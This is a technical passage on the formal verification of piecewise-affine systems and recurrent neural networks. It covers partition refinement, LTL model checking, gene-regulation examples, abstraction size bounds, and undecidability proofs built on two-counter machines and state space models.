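No number of these rotations adds up to a whole number of right angles. The points that never leave the square are therefore exactly those in the disc of radius 1 that touches its four sides. Each round of refinement cuts corners off the undecided region, but the region is always a polygon larger than the disc and containing it. The largest ball that fits inside the region always has radius 1, so no limit below 1 on that radius stops the process. The 2007 version limited the number of rounds, which does stop it.

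### Refinement guided by the formula

A bisimulation preserves every LTL formula, which is more than we need to check a single formula φ. Yordanov and colleagues' formula-guided method searches for a partition with a weaker property, called φ-equivalence. Within each region, φ must hold for every state or for none, but the states may otherwise behave differently. For example, suppose some points of a region step into a red region and the others into a blue one. The partition is not a bisimulation, but the region need not be split if φ is "the next region is red or blue".

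The method searches for such a partition using the product of the quotient and an automaton for φ. Unlike the usual model-checking procedure, which uses an automaton for ¬φ, it requires the automaton to be deterministic, so that each word has exactly one path. In a nondeterministic automaton, one word could have both accepting and non-accepting paths, so finding both kinds from a pair would not show that the quotient has both good and bad runs.

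The product's pairs fall into three sets:

- **S_Y:** every run from the pair is accepting.
- **S_N:** no run from the pair is accepting.
- **S_?:** some runs from the pair are accepting and others are not.

The algorithm splits the regions that occur in S_?, updates the product to match, recomputes the three sets and repeats. If S_? becomes empty, the partition is φ-equivalent and the answer is exact. If the refinement takes too long, a limit on region size again stops it.

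For the example on the interval from 0 to 4, the automaton for the formula "eventually below 1" starts in a waiting state, moves to an accepting state when it reads "below 1", and stays there. The pair (Low, waiting) belongs to S_Y. The pair (High, waiting) belongs to S_?, because a run can loop there forever or move to Low. Splitting High at 2 removes the loop and puts every pair in S_Y.

The original formula, "eventually always below 1", needs a different kind of automaton, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express "eventually always". Yordanov and colleagues therefore propose deterministic Rabin automata for full LTL. These can require that a run visit certain states only finitely often. In this example the two formulas hold from the same states, since no run leaves Low.

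The product can save work because the same region may occur in several pairs. A region might be undecided when paired with an automaton state from before an event, but decided when paired with a state from after it. The method then splits only the undecided pair. The earlier algorithm also ends with a φ-equivalent partition if it decides every region, but it model-checks the quotient repeatedly and rebuilds a larger product.

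Both methods are available as MATLAB programs, FaPAS for the first and FFaPAS for the formula-guided version. CPS-VO's *FaPAS*, an entry in an online catalogue of research tools, describes both as provably correct but computationally demanding and generally conservative, and reports that FFaPAS can in many cases find a solution of comparable quality faster than FaPAS.

### Uncertain parameters and inputs

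So far, each mode has had a fixed matrix and vector. If the vector bᵢ can instead take any value in a polytope, each point has many possible successors. Within a mode, Post and Pre of a polytope are still polytopes, so the algorithm still works, though it needs more computation. An input has the same effect, because if the rule is x′ = Ax + Bu + b and u can be any point in a polytope, then Bu + b also ranges over a polytope.

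Uncertain matrices are harder to handle, because Post of a polytope may no longer be convex and the method has no exact way to compute Pre. *Formal Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems under Parameter Uncertainty* (Yordanov and Belta, 2008) solves this by over-approximating Post. It applies every extreme matrix to every corner of the region, adds every extreme vector, and takes the convex hull of the resulting points. This can add transitions that the real system does not have, but it never omits any that the system does have, so the states in Yes remain correct.

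The number of extreme matrices grows quickly with matrix size. If every entry varies independently within an interval, there are 16 extreme matrices for a 2 × 2 matrix and 33,554,432 for a 5 × 5 matrix.

Without an exact Pre, the algorithm cannot cut a region along the boundary where its points' behaviour changes, so it halves the region along every coordinate and recomputes the transitions. In n dimensions, this gives 2ⁿ pieces.

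When the parameters are uncertain, even a perfect partition may leave some regions undecided. A single starting point can have one run that satisfies the formula and another that violates it, depending on the parameter values. Splitting regions further cannot separate runs that start at the same point. Such a point does not belong in the answer anyway, since the method looks for states from which every run satisfies the formula.

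### Gene networks

The experiments apply these methods to two small models of gene regulation. In one, the genetic toggle switch, two genes each produce a protein that represses the other gene. The state consists of the two protein concentrations. A gene is fully active when the concentration of its repressor is below one threshold, almost inactive above a second threshold, and partly active in between. With three ranges for each protein, the model has nine rectangular regions.

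The 2007 paper gives the parameters. In region 7, for example, the rule is

x₁′ = 0.741x₁ + 23.845
x₂′ = 0.549x₂ + 3.384

A run that stays in this region approaches the point where x′ = x, at about (92.1, 7.5), where the first protein is abundant and the second is scarce. Region 3 has a similar point at about (17.0, 77.5), where the first protein is scarce and the second is abundant. These points are the two stable settings of the switch, and a run that enters region 3 or region 7 never leaves it. The question is which starting concentrations lead to which setting.

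Yordanov and colleagues first used the formulas "eventually always in region 3" and "eventually always in region 7". The two sets of starting states they found lie on either side of an undecided strip, and most of the work went into refining the regions near this strip. The two 2010 papers dropped "always", which makes no difference because runs cannot leave either region.

The second model, the repressilator, has three genes and produces oscillations, with three state variables and 27 starting regions. Yordanov and Belta looked for starting states from which every run oscillates, with the first protein reaching high concentrations. This property is more demanding than the one for the toggle switch, because reaching a region once is not enough. The algorithm proved the property for every starting state outside one small part of the state space.

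All the run times below are for a 3.4 GHz computer with 1 GB of memory.

| Model | Method | Dimensions | Starting regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle switch | 2007 version, 30 rounds | 2 | 9 | Under 30 minutes |
| Toggle switch | 2010 algorithm, fixed parameters | 2 | 9 | Under 20 seconds |
| Toggle switch | 2010 algorithm, uncertain parameters | 2 | 9 | Under 10 minutes |
| Toggle switch | Formula-guided refinement | 2 | 9 | Under 20 seconds |
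| Repressilator | 2010 algorithm | 3 | 27 | Under 20 minutes |

The times are not directly comparable because the methods stopped at different levels of detail. The formula-guided run used a size limit of 2, on axes from 0 to 100, and stopped without finding a φ-equivalent partition. It still proved the two formulas for most of the state space.

With 1% uncertainty in each parameter, the first quotient still shows that runs cannot leave region 3 or region 7. With 5%, it no longer shows this for region 7, so it does not guarantee that the first gene stays active once switched on. With 10%, the guarantee for region 3 is lost as well. Some of this loss may come from the over-approximation of Post rather than from real runs that leave the regions.

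These are very small systems. If each of n variables has three ranges, there are 3ⁿ regions before any refinement, or 59,049 for ten variables. Yordanov and Belta write that their method is not suitable for high dimensions or for problems that need many rounds. They also point out that more efficient tools exist for simple reachability questions, such as those about the toggle switch. Their method has the advantage of handling any LTL formula.

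### Stable linear systems

Some piecewise-affine systems do have a finite bisimulation, at least on the part of the state space that matters. Ding, Lazar and Belta prove this for linear systems x′ = Ax in which every run approaches the origin. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the origin that falls at every step. They define it as

V(x) = the largest absolute value among the entries of Lx

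where L is a suitable matrix. There is a number ρ below 1 such that V(Ax) ≤ ρV(x) for every x. The set of points with V(x) ≤ Γ is a polytope, because each entry of Lx must lie between −Γ and Γ.

The user chooses a small polytope D around the origin, given by V(x) ≤ Γ₀, and a larger polytope in which to analyse the system. The algorithm divides the space between them into slices, with boundaries where V equals Γ₀/ρ, Γ₀/ρ² and so on. Each step reduces V to at most ρ times its previous value, so every point in a slice moves to a slice closer to the origin or into D.

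The algorithm treats D as a single state with a transition to itself and works outwards. At each slice, it computes Pre of every region in the slice and uses the results to cut the slices further out. By the time it reaches a slice, it has already divided everywhere the slice's points can step to, so no later cut can affect that slice. The algorithm ends when it reaches the outermost slice.

Pre moved each new boundary closer to zero in the doubling machine, but in a stable system it moves the boundaries outwards until they leave the area under analysis. The terminating example above stops for the same reason. Its second rule halves x, so the boundaries at 1, 2 and 4 act as the edges of two slices with ρ = 1/2.

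Ding and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional system with ρ = 0.94. V was 5.063 on the boundary of D and 10 on the outer boundary, so the method needed 11 slices. The algorithm took three minutes and returned a bisimulation with 320 states. They used this bisimulation to find the starting states from which a run never visits one region, eventually visits another, and satisfies a further condition on the order of its visits.

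Aydin Gol and colleagues extended the proof to systems that can switch between several matrices at any step. Alternating between two matrices can drive a run away from the origin even if each is stable on its own, so the method assumes that a single function V decreases under every matrix. In their example, they added a second matrix to Ding and colleagues' system and kept the same inner and outer polytopes. The bisimulation grew from 320 to 9,677 states and took two hours to compute. Checking a formula on it took two minutes.

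The drawback is that the bisimulation doesn't describe what happens inside D, so Aydin Gol and colleagues restrict the formulas to properties that can be proved from a finite beginning of a run, such as reaching one region while avoiding another. One can make D smaller, but this adds slices and usually many more regions.

A 2017 book by Belta and colleagues collects much of this work. It has chapters on the largest set of states that satisfies a formula, on finite bisimulations, and on choosing parameters or designing a controller so that a system satisfies a formula.

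### How the number of regions grows

Researchers have long known that finite quotients become very large in high dimensions, but Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) report in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* that no earlier formal results related size to accuracy. They derive a lower bound by treating a quotient as lossy compression. The quotient replaces each run of the real system with one of finitely many descriptions, and its error is the average deviation between the system's runs and the quotient's runs.

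Their starting point is a theorem from information theory. If an n-dimensional set of messages has to be compressed into N possible codes, the mean squared error is at least

C · N^(−2/n)

The constant C depends on the set and on how the messages are distributed. The runs of an n-dimensional deterministic system also form an n-dimensional set, since the starting state determines the rest of the run. Making the typical error one tenth as large therefore multiplies the bound on the number of regions by 10ⁿ, which is 100 in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

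The constant also reflects the complexity of the system's behaviour. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer give the example x′ = 2x, with the whole-number part removed so that x stays between 0 and 1. The starting states form a line of length 1. If we plot each run of three states as a point in three dimensions, we get four line segments with a total length of √21, about 4.6. Each further step roughly doubles the total length. A greater total length means higher entropy, which raises the bound if everything else stays the same.

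This result limits how accurately a quotient of a given size can follow a system on average, whatever method produced the quotient. Some properties can still be checked with a small quotient. The example on the interval from 0 to 4 needed only three regions, although these regions give very little information about the exact value of x. The bound is more relevant when a property depends on small differences between states. It applies only to deterministic systems without inputs.

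One way to avoid the growth is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes two main kinds of abstraction, finite quotients and simpler systems of lower dimension, and notes that they can be combined by building a finite quotient of the lower-dimensional system. The guarantee carries over to the original system only if the analysis accounts for the difference between the original and lower-dimensional systems.

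Another approach is to follow a set of states forwards for a limited number of steps instead of computing a quotient. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Xie, Betz and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems whose regions are known but whose matrices are not. The method first uses noisy measurements to compute, for each mode, a set of matrices guaranteed to contain the true one. At each step, the algorithm intersects the current set of states with each mode's polytope, applies every possible matrix for that mode, adds the noise, and takes the union of the results.

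They store these unions compactly as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope describes each point by some coordinates between −1 and 1, some that must be exactly −1 or 1, and a list of linear equations. With 20 coordinates of the second kind, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 1,048,576 convex pieces. Intersecting the set with a half-space adds only one coordinate and one equation. Testing whether the set contains a bad state is harder, because it can require a search through the combinations of −1 and 1. The method over-approximates the states reachable within the chosen number of steps, so it can prove that the system avoids a bad region during that time, but it cannot prove a property such as "eventually always below 1".

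## Undecidability and endless refinement in piecewise-affine systems

A computer can carry out every step of partition refinement on a piecewise-affine system, but the steps may never end. This happens even in one dimension, with the clip version of the doubling machine. In higher dimensions, no algorithm of any kind can always determine whether a piecewise-affine system will reach a given set of states.

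### Endless refinement on the doubling machine

For h′ = clip(2h), the property "h eventually reaches 0.5" holds for every h in (0, 1], but k rounds of refinement certify only the states from 2^−(k+1) to 1. After twenty rounds, only the positive states below about 0.0000005 are still undecided, but no finite number of rounds decides every positive state.

This machine has no finite bisimulation, so cutting in different places would not help. Two states in the same region of a bisimulation must take the same number of steps to reach 0.5, because their labels match and their successors also share a region. The state 2^−(k+1) takes k steps, so a bisimulation must have a different region for every k.

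A ranking function nevertheless proves the property for every positive starting value. Endless refinement therefore shows only that one algorithm fails on one machine. Proving undecidability requires showing that every algorithm fails on at least one machine in the class. It is harder to identify the simplest systems for which reachability is undecidable. *Refining the Undecidability Frontier of Hybrid Automata* described the decidability of reachability as still open for a class of systems equivalent to one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps.

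### Two-counter machines

The usual way to prove a reachability problem undecidable is to show that the systems in question can imitate a general-purpose computer. An algorithm for the reachability problem would then also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Two-counter machines are convenient for such proofs because they are so simple. A two-counter machine has a program with numbered lines and two counters, each holding a whole number that is never negative. There are four instructions:

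- **INC(i)** adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
- **DEC(i)** subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already zero, and moves to the next line.
- **JZ(i, m)** jumps to line m if counter i is zero, and otherwise moves to the next line.
- **STOP** ends the program.

Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it reaches STOP. Two counters are enough because one of them can hold several numbers, for example a, b and c as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles this counter by repeatedly taking 1 from it and adding 2 to the other, then moving the result back. With enough such numbers, the machine can represent the contents of a computer's memory.

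Here is a program with four lines:

0: INC(0)
1: JZ(0, 3)
2: JZ(1, 0)
3: STOP

With states written as (line number, counter 0, counter 1), the machine starts at (0, 0, 0) and moves through (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Counter 0 keeps growing, so the machine never repeats a state, and it never stops.

### Building a counter machine from ReLU units

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study systems in which a feedforward network controls a physical process, called the plant. For any two-counter machine, they construct a ReLU network that carries out one step of the machine. The plant in their proof only feeds the network's output back as its next input, so the system applies the network repeatedly to its own output, without external input. Its state consists of the line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁.

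The network needs to detect which line the machine is on. For line ℓ, it computes

aₗ = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ))

If p = ℓ, this is 1 − 0 = 1. If p = ℓ + 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0. For larger p the outer ReLU's input is negative, and for smaller p both inner terms are zero. For whole numbers p, aₗ is therefore 1 on line ℓ and 0 on every other line.

Each instruction then has its own small group of units, which Schilling and Zimmermann call a gadget. The following formulas compute the same outputs as their gadgets for instructions on counter 0:

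| Instruction on line ℓ | New value of c₀ | New value of p |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | c₀ + aₗ | p + aₗ |
| DEC(0) | ReLU(c₀ − aₗ) | p + aₗ |
| JZ(0, m) | c₀ | p + aₗ + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(aₗ − c₀) |

In the last row, ReLU(aₗ − c₀) is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is zero. The new line number is then ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m, as the jump requires. If the machine is on a different line, aₗ is 0 and the gadget returns the state unchanged.

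All the gadgets run in parallel. A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, since STOP does not need one. Except on the STOP line, exactly one gadget carries out an instruction and the other k − 2 return the old state. The output layer therefore adds the results and subtracts k − 2 copies of the old state. If the example program is in state (2, 1, 0), the gadgets for lines 0 and 1 return the line number 2, and the gadget for line 2 returns 0. Their sum is 4, and subtracting two copies of the old line number gives 0, the correct next line. On the STOP line, every aₗ is 0 and the state no longer changes.

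The network reaches a state with line number k − 1 if and only if the program stops, so reachability for these networks is undecidable. Three inputs and outputs are enough because a configuration consists of three numbers, whatever the length of the program. A longer program makes the network wider but not deeper, because its gadgets are placed side by side. Schilling and Zimmermann's layout has six hidden layers, and the more compact formulas above would fit into three. The weights are integers, there is a single initial state, and the target condition is that one output equals a given constant.

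They also give a version with only one hidden layer. It places the original hidden layers side by side and lets each pass its results to the next, so that one step of the program takes seven steps of the network. Seven further units pass a single 1 around a ring, and a target state counts only when the 1 is back at its starting place. The price is that the number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program. We can merge this network's output layer with the weighted sums at the start of the next step, which gives

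h′ = ReLU(Wh + b)

A plain recurrent ReLU network without inputs has a piecewise-affine update rule, because each ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. The undecidability result for such networks therefore also applies to piecewise-affine systems.

### Recurrent networks as general-purpose computers

In Schilling and Zimmermann's construction the counters can grow without limit, so the states do not fit into a polytope. Siegelmann and Sontag's much older networks keep the state inside a cube, because their units have rational weights and clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) proved that a network with fewer than 100,000 of these units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program supplied to it as data. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) reduced this to 1,058 units.

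The network stores the Turing machine's tape as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the current position. Each stack is a single base-4 number q, in which the digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The stack with 1 on top and 0 below is 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. A unit can read the top bit by clipping 4q − 2, which gives 1 here. Computing 4q − 3 then removes this bit and leaves 1/4, the code for a stack that contains only 0. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers with different first digits, so a clipped linear unit can output exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary binary would work less well because numbers just below and just above 0.5 have different first digits but can be arbitrarily close.

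Because the simulated machine is universal, the problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network. No algorithm can determine for every rational starting state of this network whether a certain unit will ever reach 1. Yordanov and Belta's method looks for the largest set of starting states from which a formula holds, and no algorithm can compute that set exactly for this network.

Siegelmann and Sontag also compare types of unit by asking whether it is decidable if a given unit ever takes the value 0. The question is decidable if every unit outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. They considered it probably decidable for purely linear units, based on a conjecture in number theory. Clipped units combine a linear piece with two constant pieces, which makes the question undecidable.

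*Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hyötyniemi, 1996) gives a more direct construction with units that set negative values to zero, as ReLU does. The network has one unit for each variable and one for each program line, plus two extra units for each conditional jump. A program that copies a number from x to y has two variables and three lines, one of which is a jump, so it needs seven units. The network computes until its state stops changing, and no algorithm can determine in general whether this will happen.

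Bollig's undecidability proof for networks that read words uses the hidden units to store the probabilities that a randomised automaton is in each of its states. Each input letter applies its own matrix to these probabilities, and ReLU sets the contributions from the other letters' matrices to zero. No algorithm can determine in general whether such an automaton accepts some word with sufficiently high probability.

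#### Smooth units

These constructions use exact zeros and ones, which smooth units cannot reliably produce. In a network with the activation function 2/(1 + e⁻ˣ) − 1, which equals tanh(x/2), even the logical "and" of two exact bits comes out slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on the bits. Every small error spreads to the other units and can corrupt the stored data. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996) overcame this difficulty for this function in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*.

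Their solution is a machine that stores its data in the timing of alarm clocks. For example, it represents the number n by a clock that goes off n steps after a reference clock. A small controller stays idle until a clock goes off, acts for a fixed number of steps, and then becomes idle again. It can delay a clock by one step or lengthen its period by one step. Because the controller is idle most of the time, the network can repair its data faster than errors corrupt it. One unit exceeds 3/4 if the simulated program halts, and otherwise stays below 1/4.

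The simulation can take exponentially many steps in the length of the original computation, but this does not affect decidability. Reachability is therefore undecidable for sigmoid networks as well as for ReLU networks and other piecewise-affine systems. Undecidability cannot explain why a method would work on piecewise-affine machines but fail on smooth ones, as Aoshima and Usui suggest.

### The boundary for hybrid automata

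Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose clocks all run at the same speed. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, investigated how far this result extends. A hybrid automaton is a finite-state machine with real-valued variables that change continuously between transitions. In a rectangular automaton, the limits on each variable's speed can depend on the current location. In their example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second when a valve is in one position and rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second when it is in the other.

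Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability for rectangular automata is decidable, and in PSPACE, under two conditions:

- The automaton never compares two variables that have different speed intervals.
- Whenever a variable's speed interval changes, the automaton gives the variable a new value that does not depend on the old one.

Their algorithm translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 variables, which existing methods can then analyse.

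Dropping either condition makes reachability undecidable. Without the condition on new values, adding one stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough. A stopwatch runs at the same speed as the clocks but can pause and keep its value. Without the condition on comparisons, adding one variable with a constant speed other than 1 is enough. Both proofs use two-counter machines.

The conditions exclude many ordinary systems. The water tank violates the condition on new values because the water level does not jump when the valve moves. A recurrent network is not a rectangular automaton, since it works in discrete steps, but neither restriction holds for it. Its weighted sums combine different variables at every step, and each new value normally depends on the old ones.

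### What undecidability does not rule out

A verifier may still be able to prove a property of a particular network, even if the network has infinitely many reachable states. The network for the four-line program is an example. The following condition holds at the start, and every step preserves it:

c₁ = 0, and either p = 0, or p is 1 or 2 and c₀ ≥ 1

The jump on line 1 never happens because c₀ is at least 1 there, and the jump on line 2 always happens because c₁ is zero. The network therefore never reaches STOP. Although the counter grows forever, checking this invariant requires only linear arithmetic on a single step.

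If a piecewise-affine system starts from a single known state, simulating it with exact arithmetic will eventually reveal any violation of a safety property. Schilling and Zimmermann show that an algorithm can do the same for a whole polyhedron of initial states, which is a possibly unbounded set defined by linear inequalities. They represent each real number by its infinite sequence of binary digits, so that a Büchi automaton can recognise which output sequences the network produces from which input sequences in one step. Combining k copies of this automaton describes k steps, and the network can reach the target in k steps exactly when the combined automaton accepts some input. The algorithm tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The method also covers networks that control certain plants with several linear modes, including models of adaptive cruise control.

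If the system is safe, this search never ends. A second search could run alongside it, trying every invariant that consists of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. Linear arithmetic is decidable, so a computer can check each candidate. If every safe ReLU network had such an invariant, one of the two searches would always succeed, and reachability would be decidable. Reachability is undecidable, so some safe ReLU networks have no such invariant. Any verifier that proves safety by finding one will therefore fail to prove some true properties.

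Questions about a fixed number of steps remain decidable for piecewise-linear systems. Running a ReLU network for T steps is the same as running a feedforward network made of T copies of the update, and checking linear conditions on such a network is NP-complete. The two-counter proofs do not apply because they rely on an unbounded number of steps.

### Do the proofs depend on exact numbers?

Real devices do not store numbers exactly, so these results may not apply to them. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, a stack with n symbols requires 2n binary digits. Schilling and Zimmermann's network avoids fractions but needs whole numbers of unlimited size. Small errors in its counters would also accumulate, because a ReLU network with finitely many linear pieces cannot round every number to the nearest whole number. Kilian and Siegelmann describe their construction as "exquisitely sensitive" to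 noise and rounding.

*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, supports the objection by proving that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the power of such machines to that of finite automata. One of their examples is a recurrent sigmoid network with Gaussian noise. Roughly, noise makes nearby states hard to tell apart, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many of them.

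The result limits what a noisy network can reliably compute, but it does not make verification easy, because it does not give the verifier a small automaton to check. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so it can push the network into a bad state with some tiny probability, and the verifier has to give a guarantee about probabilities instead of one about every run.

In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) consider an error of up to ε at every step instead of random noise. A system is robust if the states it can reach for every ε > 0 are the same states it can reach without errors. Asarin and Bouajjani prove that reachability is decidable for robust systems, including robust piecewise-affine maps.

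We can try to decide whether a system with a single starting state and a bounded state space is safe by running two searches at once. One simulates the system exactly and looks for a bad state. The other divides the state space into smaller and smaller cells and builds a quotient each time. In a quotient, each move from one cell to the next starts at some point in the first cell, but this may not be the point where the previous move arrived. The two points are at most a cell's width apart, so every path through the quotient is a run of the system with errors of at most that size. If the system is safe even with small errors, a fine enough grid will therefore prove it safe. Neither search ends if the system is safe only without errors.

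The doubling machine has exactly one such starting state, h = 0. From 0 it never reaches 0.5, but any positive error can make it do so. From h = −0.1 it also never reaches 0.5, and cells of width 0.04 are enough to prove this. Partition refinement makes endless cuts that converge to 0, where the answer is not robust.

Robustness therefore restores decidability, but exploiting it can take a lot of computation. With ten variables between −1 and 1, a grid with cells of width 0.01 has about 10²³ cells. Asarin and Bouajjani also showed that allowing arbitrarily small errors does not make reachability decidable for systems in general.

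Limited precision also makes reachability decidable, because the network then has finitely many states, but it has a similar drawback. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ before it overflows, so in practice, waiting for a network with such a counter to repeat a state is no better than if the network had infinitely many states.

### How state space models compare

Alsmann and Lange's results on whether a state space model accepts any word show how precision and input length affect decidability. Each layer of the model computes

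hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

and then applies a small ReLU network to the result. In a time-invariant model, the matrix A is the same for every input. In a diagonal model, A can depend on the input, but it may only scale each component of the state separately.

Their undecidability proof also uses two-counter machines, but here the model checks a computation instead of performing it. Each letter of the input names an instruction and the program state that follows it, so a word describes a possible run. The model has three layers:

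1. The first layer adds up the increments and decrements to find the value of each counter.
2. The second layer recalls the previous program state and checks that the instruction was allowed.
3. The third layer adds up the errors.

The model accepts if there are no errors and the run ends in the final state, so it accepts some word if and only if the counter machine halts.

The second layer stores earlier bits with the rule hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ. If the current bit is 0, then h is at most 1/12 when the previous bit was 0, and between 1/4 and 1/3 when it was 1. A ReLU network can distinguish these cases even with six bits of precision. The counters need more precision, but counting to n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the problem remains undecidable if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

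The problem becomes decidable if the input length or the number of bits is limited. Its difficulty then depends partly on whether the limit is written in unary or binary, since a limit of 1,000 takes a thousand marks in unary but only ten digits in binary.

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision logarithmic in input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
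| Input length limited, limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Input length limited, limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from six bits |
| Number of bits given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

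With a fixed number of bits, the model has finitely many states. If it accepts a long enough word, it must pass through the same state twice, and it also accepts the shorter word without the part between the two visits. Alsmann and Lange use this to show that a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits accepts some word of length at most 2^(2Ldb), if it accepts any. With only two layers, 16 dimensions and 8 bits, this bound is already 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. Searching for such a word still needs little memory, as it does for recurrent networks with fixed-width numbers.

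Alsmann and Lange prove PSPACE-hardness for diagonal models by translating any LTL formula about finite words into a diagonal model that accepts exactly the reversals of the words that satisfy it. To evaluate "φ until ψ", the model has to multiply a value from the previous step by the current value of φ, which requires an input-dependent matrix. Time-invariant models cannot do this in the same way, and Alsmann and Lange leave open whether the simpler updates of these models make the problem easier.

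## ReLU recurrent networks as piecewise-affine machines

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, even though ReLU is not linear, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1 while ReLU(0) is 0. Aoshima and Usui's contrast between recurrent networks and piecewise-affine machines is therefore mistaken for ReLU networks. The polytope method of Yordanov and Belta applies to these networks in principle, but in practice there are far too many regions, so most exact verifiers for ReLU networks avoid listing them.

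### One mode for each activation pattern

At any step, a ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. A unit that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and a unit that is off outputs zero. An activation pattern records which units are on. For a given pattern, the network computes

h′ = D(Wₓx + Wₕh + b)

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The pattern occurs exactly where n linear inequalities hold, one for each unit. Each pattern is therefore a mode of a piecewise-affine system, with its own polytope, matrix and vector.

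The following network has two units and no input, and its state stays in the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1:

h₁′ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
h₂′ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

The lines h₁ = h₂ and h₁ + h₂ = 1 cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern:

| Units that are on | Region | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Both | h₁ > h₂ and h₁ + h₂ > 1 | (h₁ − h₂, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
| First only | h₁ > h₂ and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | (h₁ − h₂, 0) |
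| Second only | h₁ ≤ h₂ and h₁ + h₂ > 1 | (0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
| Neither | h₁ ≤ h₂ and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 0) |

Only the first mode has an invertible matrix. Each unit that is off makes its row of the matrix zero, so the other modes flatten a triangle onto a line or a point. Yordanov and Belta's exact method excludes such maps, but a version that tracks boundaries, such as Ding and colleagues', can handle them because computing Pre by substitution does not require an inverse.

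Whether a unit is on depends on the input x as well as the state h, so the modes are polytopes in the combined space of h and x. To compute Pre, the algorithm must also eliminate x from the inequalities, and the result is still a finite union of polytopes.

### How many patterns there are

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and some networks reach this limit. For example, if each unit subtracts 0.5 from its own previous value, every pattern occurs for some set of unit values between 0 and 1. A network with 128 units can have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns. Partition refinement starts with one region for each pattern, so the starting partition for such a network would be too large to write down. A run of T steps goes through a sequence of T patterns, and there are up to 2^(nT) such sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁸⁵ for 128 units and ten steps.

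Many patterns may be impossible. The clip version of the doubling machine can be built from two ReLU units:

clip(2h) = ReLU(2h + 1) − ReLU(2h − 1) − 1

Two units have four patterns, but only three of them occur here, because the second unit can be on only if the first is on too. In general, each unit's weighted sum is zero along a hyperplane, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane and so on. In a d-dimensional space, n hyperplanes create at most

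C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes. If d = n, the sum is 2ⁿ. For smaller d it is much lower. With 128 units it is 129 for d = 1, 8,257 for d = 2 and 11,017,633 for d = 4.

This smaller bound applies when the starting states form a low-dimensional set and the network receives no outside input. For example, if a pendulum controller's hidden state always starts at zero and only the pendulum's angle and speed are unknown, then d = 2. After one step, the reachable states form flat pieces of at most two dimensions, and the next step can cut each piece into as many as 8,257 smaller ones. The bound for ten steps is therefore 8,257¹⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁹, which is far below 10³⁸⁵ but still too many pieces to list. If the network receives a new input at every step, each input adds dimensions and the bound grows faster.

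### Following the polyhedra forwards

*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) works with the regions directly, but only those that a given set of inputs can reach. The user states one condition on the input sequence and another on the output sequence, both in a version of LTL for finite sequences whose basic statements are linear inequalities. The permitted input sequences form a finite union of polyhedra, and the method propagates these through the network one unit at a time. ReLU cuts a polyhedron where the unit's value is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and projects the negative part onto the cut.

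The method stores each polyhedron as a list of corners, and cutting a polyhedron creates new corners. A polyhedron with 10 corners on one side of the cut and 10 on the other can gain up to 100 new ones, one for each line joining a corner on one side to a corner on the other. Liang and colleagues estimate that the number of corners can roughly square at each propagation step, which would turn 10 corners into 100 million after three steps.

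To limit this growth, the method encloses a polyhedron in a larger one with fewer corners. This can produce spurious violations, so the method works backwards from any suspicious output to check whether a permitted input leads to it.

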